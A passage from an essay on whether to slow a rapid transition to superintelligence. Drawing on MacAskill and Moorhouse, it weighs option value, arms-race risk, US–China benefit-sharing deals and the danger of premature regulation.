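Economists have long known that an option to decide later has value when people expect to learn something in the meantime. A city that leaves a valley undeveloped can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but it can't easily restore a valley it has flooded. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways in which a rapid transition could permanently close off such choices. A regime could copy its values into AI systems that stay loyal indefinitely, or countries could set up machines to enforce an agreement that both sides later regret. Avoiding these outcomes would keep more futures available, including ones nobody has imagined.

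Keeping options open helps only if there is time to use them. If a city waits to learn what flood defenses it needs and finds out a month before the flood, it has no time to build them. Many decisions in a compressed century might be like that. Other people may also take an option away while a decision is being delayed. For example, a country that declines to claim resources in space can claim them later only if nobody else has done so.

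Slowing the transition would give people more time to learn and respond. The grimmest scenario Vinge described in 1998 was a sudden transition during an arms race between two countries, each convinced that the first to achieve superintelligence would win permanently. As each spied on the other with improving technology, the race would be decided in its final hours, when both sides would take enormous risks. A slower transition would also ease most of the problems that speed causes for forecasters, though it would do little to make a more capable mind easier to understand.

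The strongest objection to slowing down is that countries compete. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if dangerous technologies bring growth, the countries most willing to cut corners on safety may get ahead, and careful countries may lower their standards to keep up. A country that slowed down alone might let a less careful one develop the technologies first.

Delay also leaves existing dangers in place. The novelist David Brin argued in 1998 that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that humanity needed a rapid increase in wisdom to survive. If the present world runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, a ten-year delay would add about a 1% risk. It would lower the overall risk of catastrophe only if it reduced the danger of the transition by more than that. People would also wait ten more years for any cures the transition might bring. Nobody knows these figures well,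 so slowing down is an example of Greaves's harder kind of cluelessness.

### What cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the argument that people should work only on making superintelligent machines helpful. In this argument, other preparations won't matter if the machines turn out to be hostile, and if they turn out to be helpful, they can solve the remaining problems better than we can. They agree that some work can wait. For example, someone who searches by hand for new drugs today may find that machines soon repeat years of her work in an afternoon.

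One test of whether to prepare for a problem now is whether it will arrive, or the chance to deal with it will disappear, before AI can help. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the more capable AI that came later. Negotiating treaties, training officials and replacing leaders can take years, and faster machines may not speed these up much.

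Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might agree now to share the benefits of superintelligence, because a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of having everything. If the value of resources grows with the square root of the amount, and having everything is worth 1, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share, so the agreement would have to bind the winner. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that.

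The test also requires people to forecast the order in which problems and solutions will arrive, which may be as hard as forecasting the problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their list of problems is incomplete and that nobody may have imagined most future technologies yet. They therefore favour measures that would improve decisions in general, such as letting civil servants use the best AI systems and helping responsible people into positions of power. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a signal that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without a signal, each step might seem too small to justify a response.

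Acting early is also risky, because the people who write the first rules know the least. In 1865 the British Parliament required anyone driving an engine on the road to have a person walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The rule was meant for heavy steam engines that frightened horses, but motorists had to keep a walker in front of their cars until 1896. But countries have struggled to agree on a replacement for the main treaty on outer space, which dates from 1967, so they might have no treaty at all if they had waited until they understood space better.
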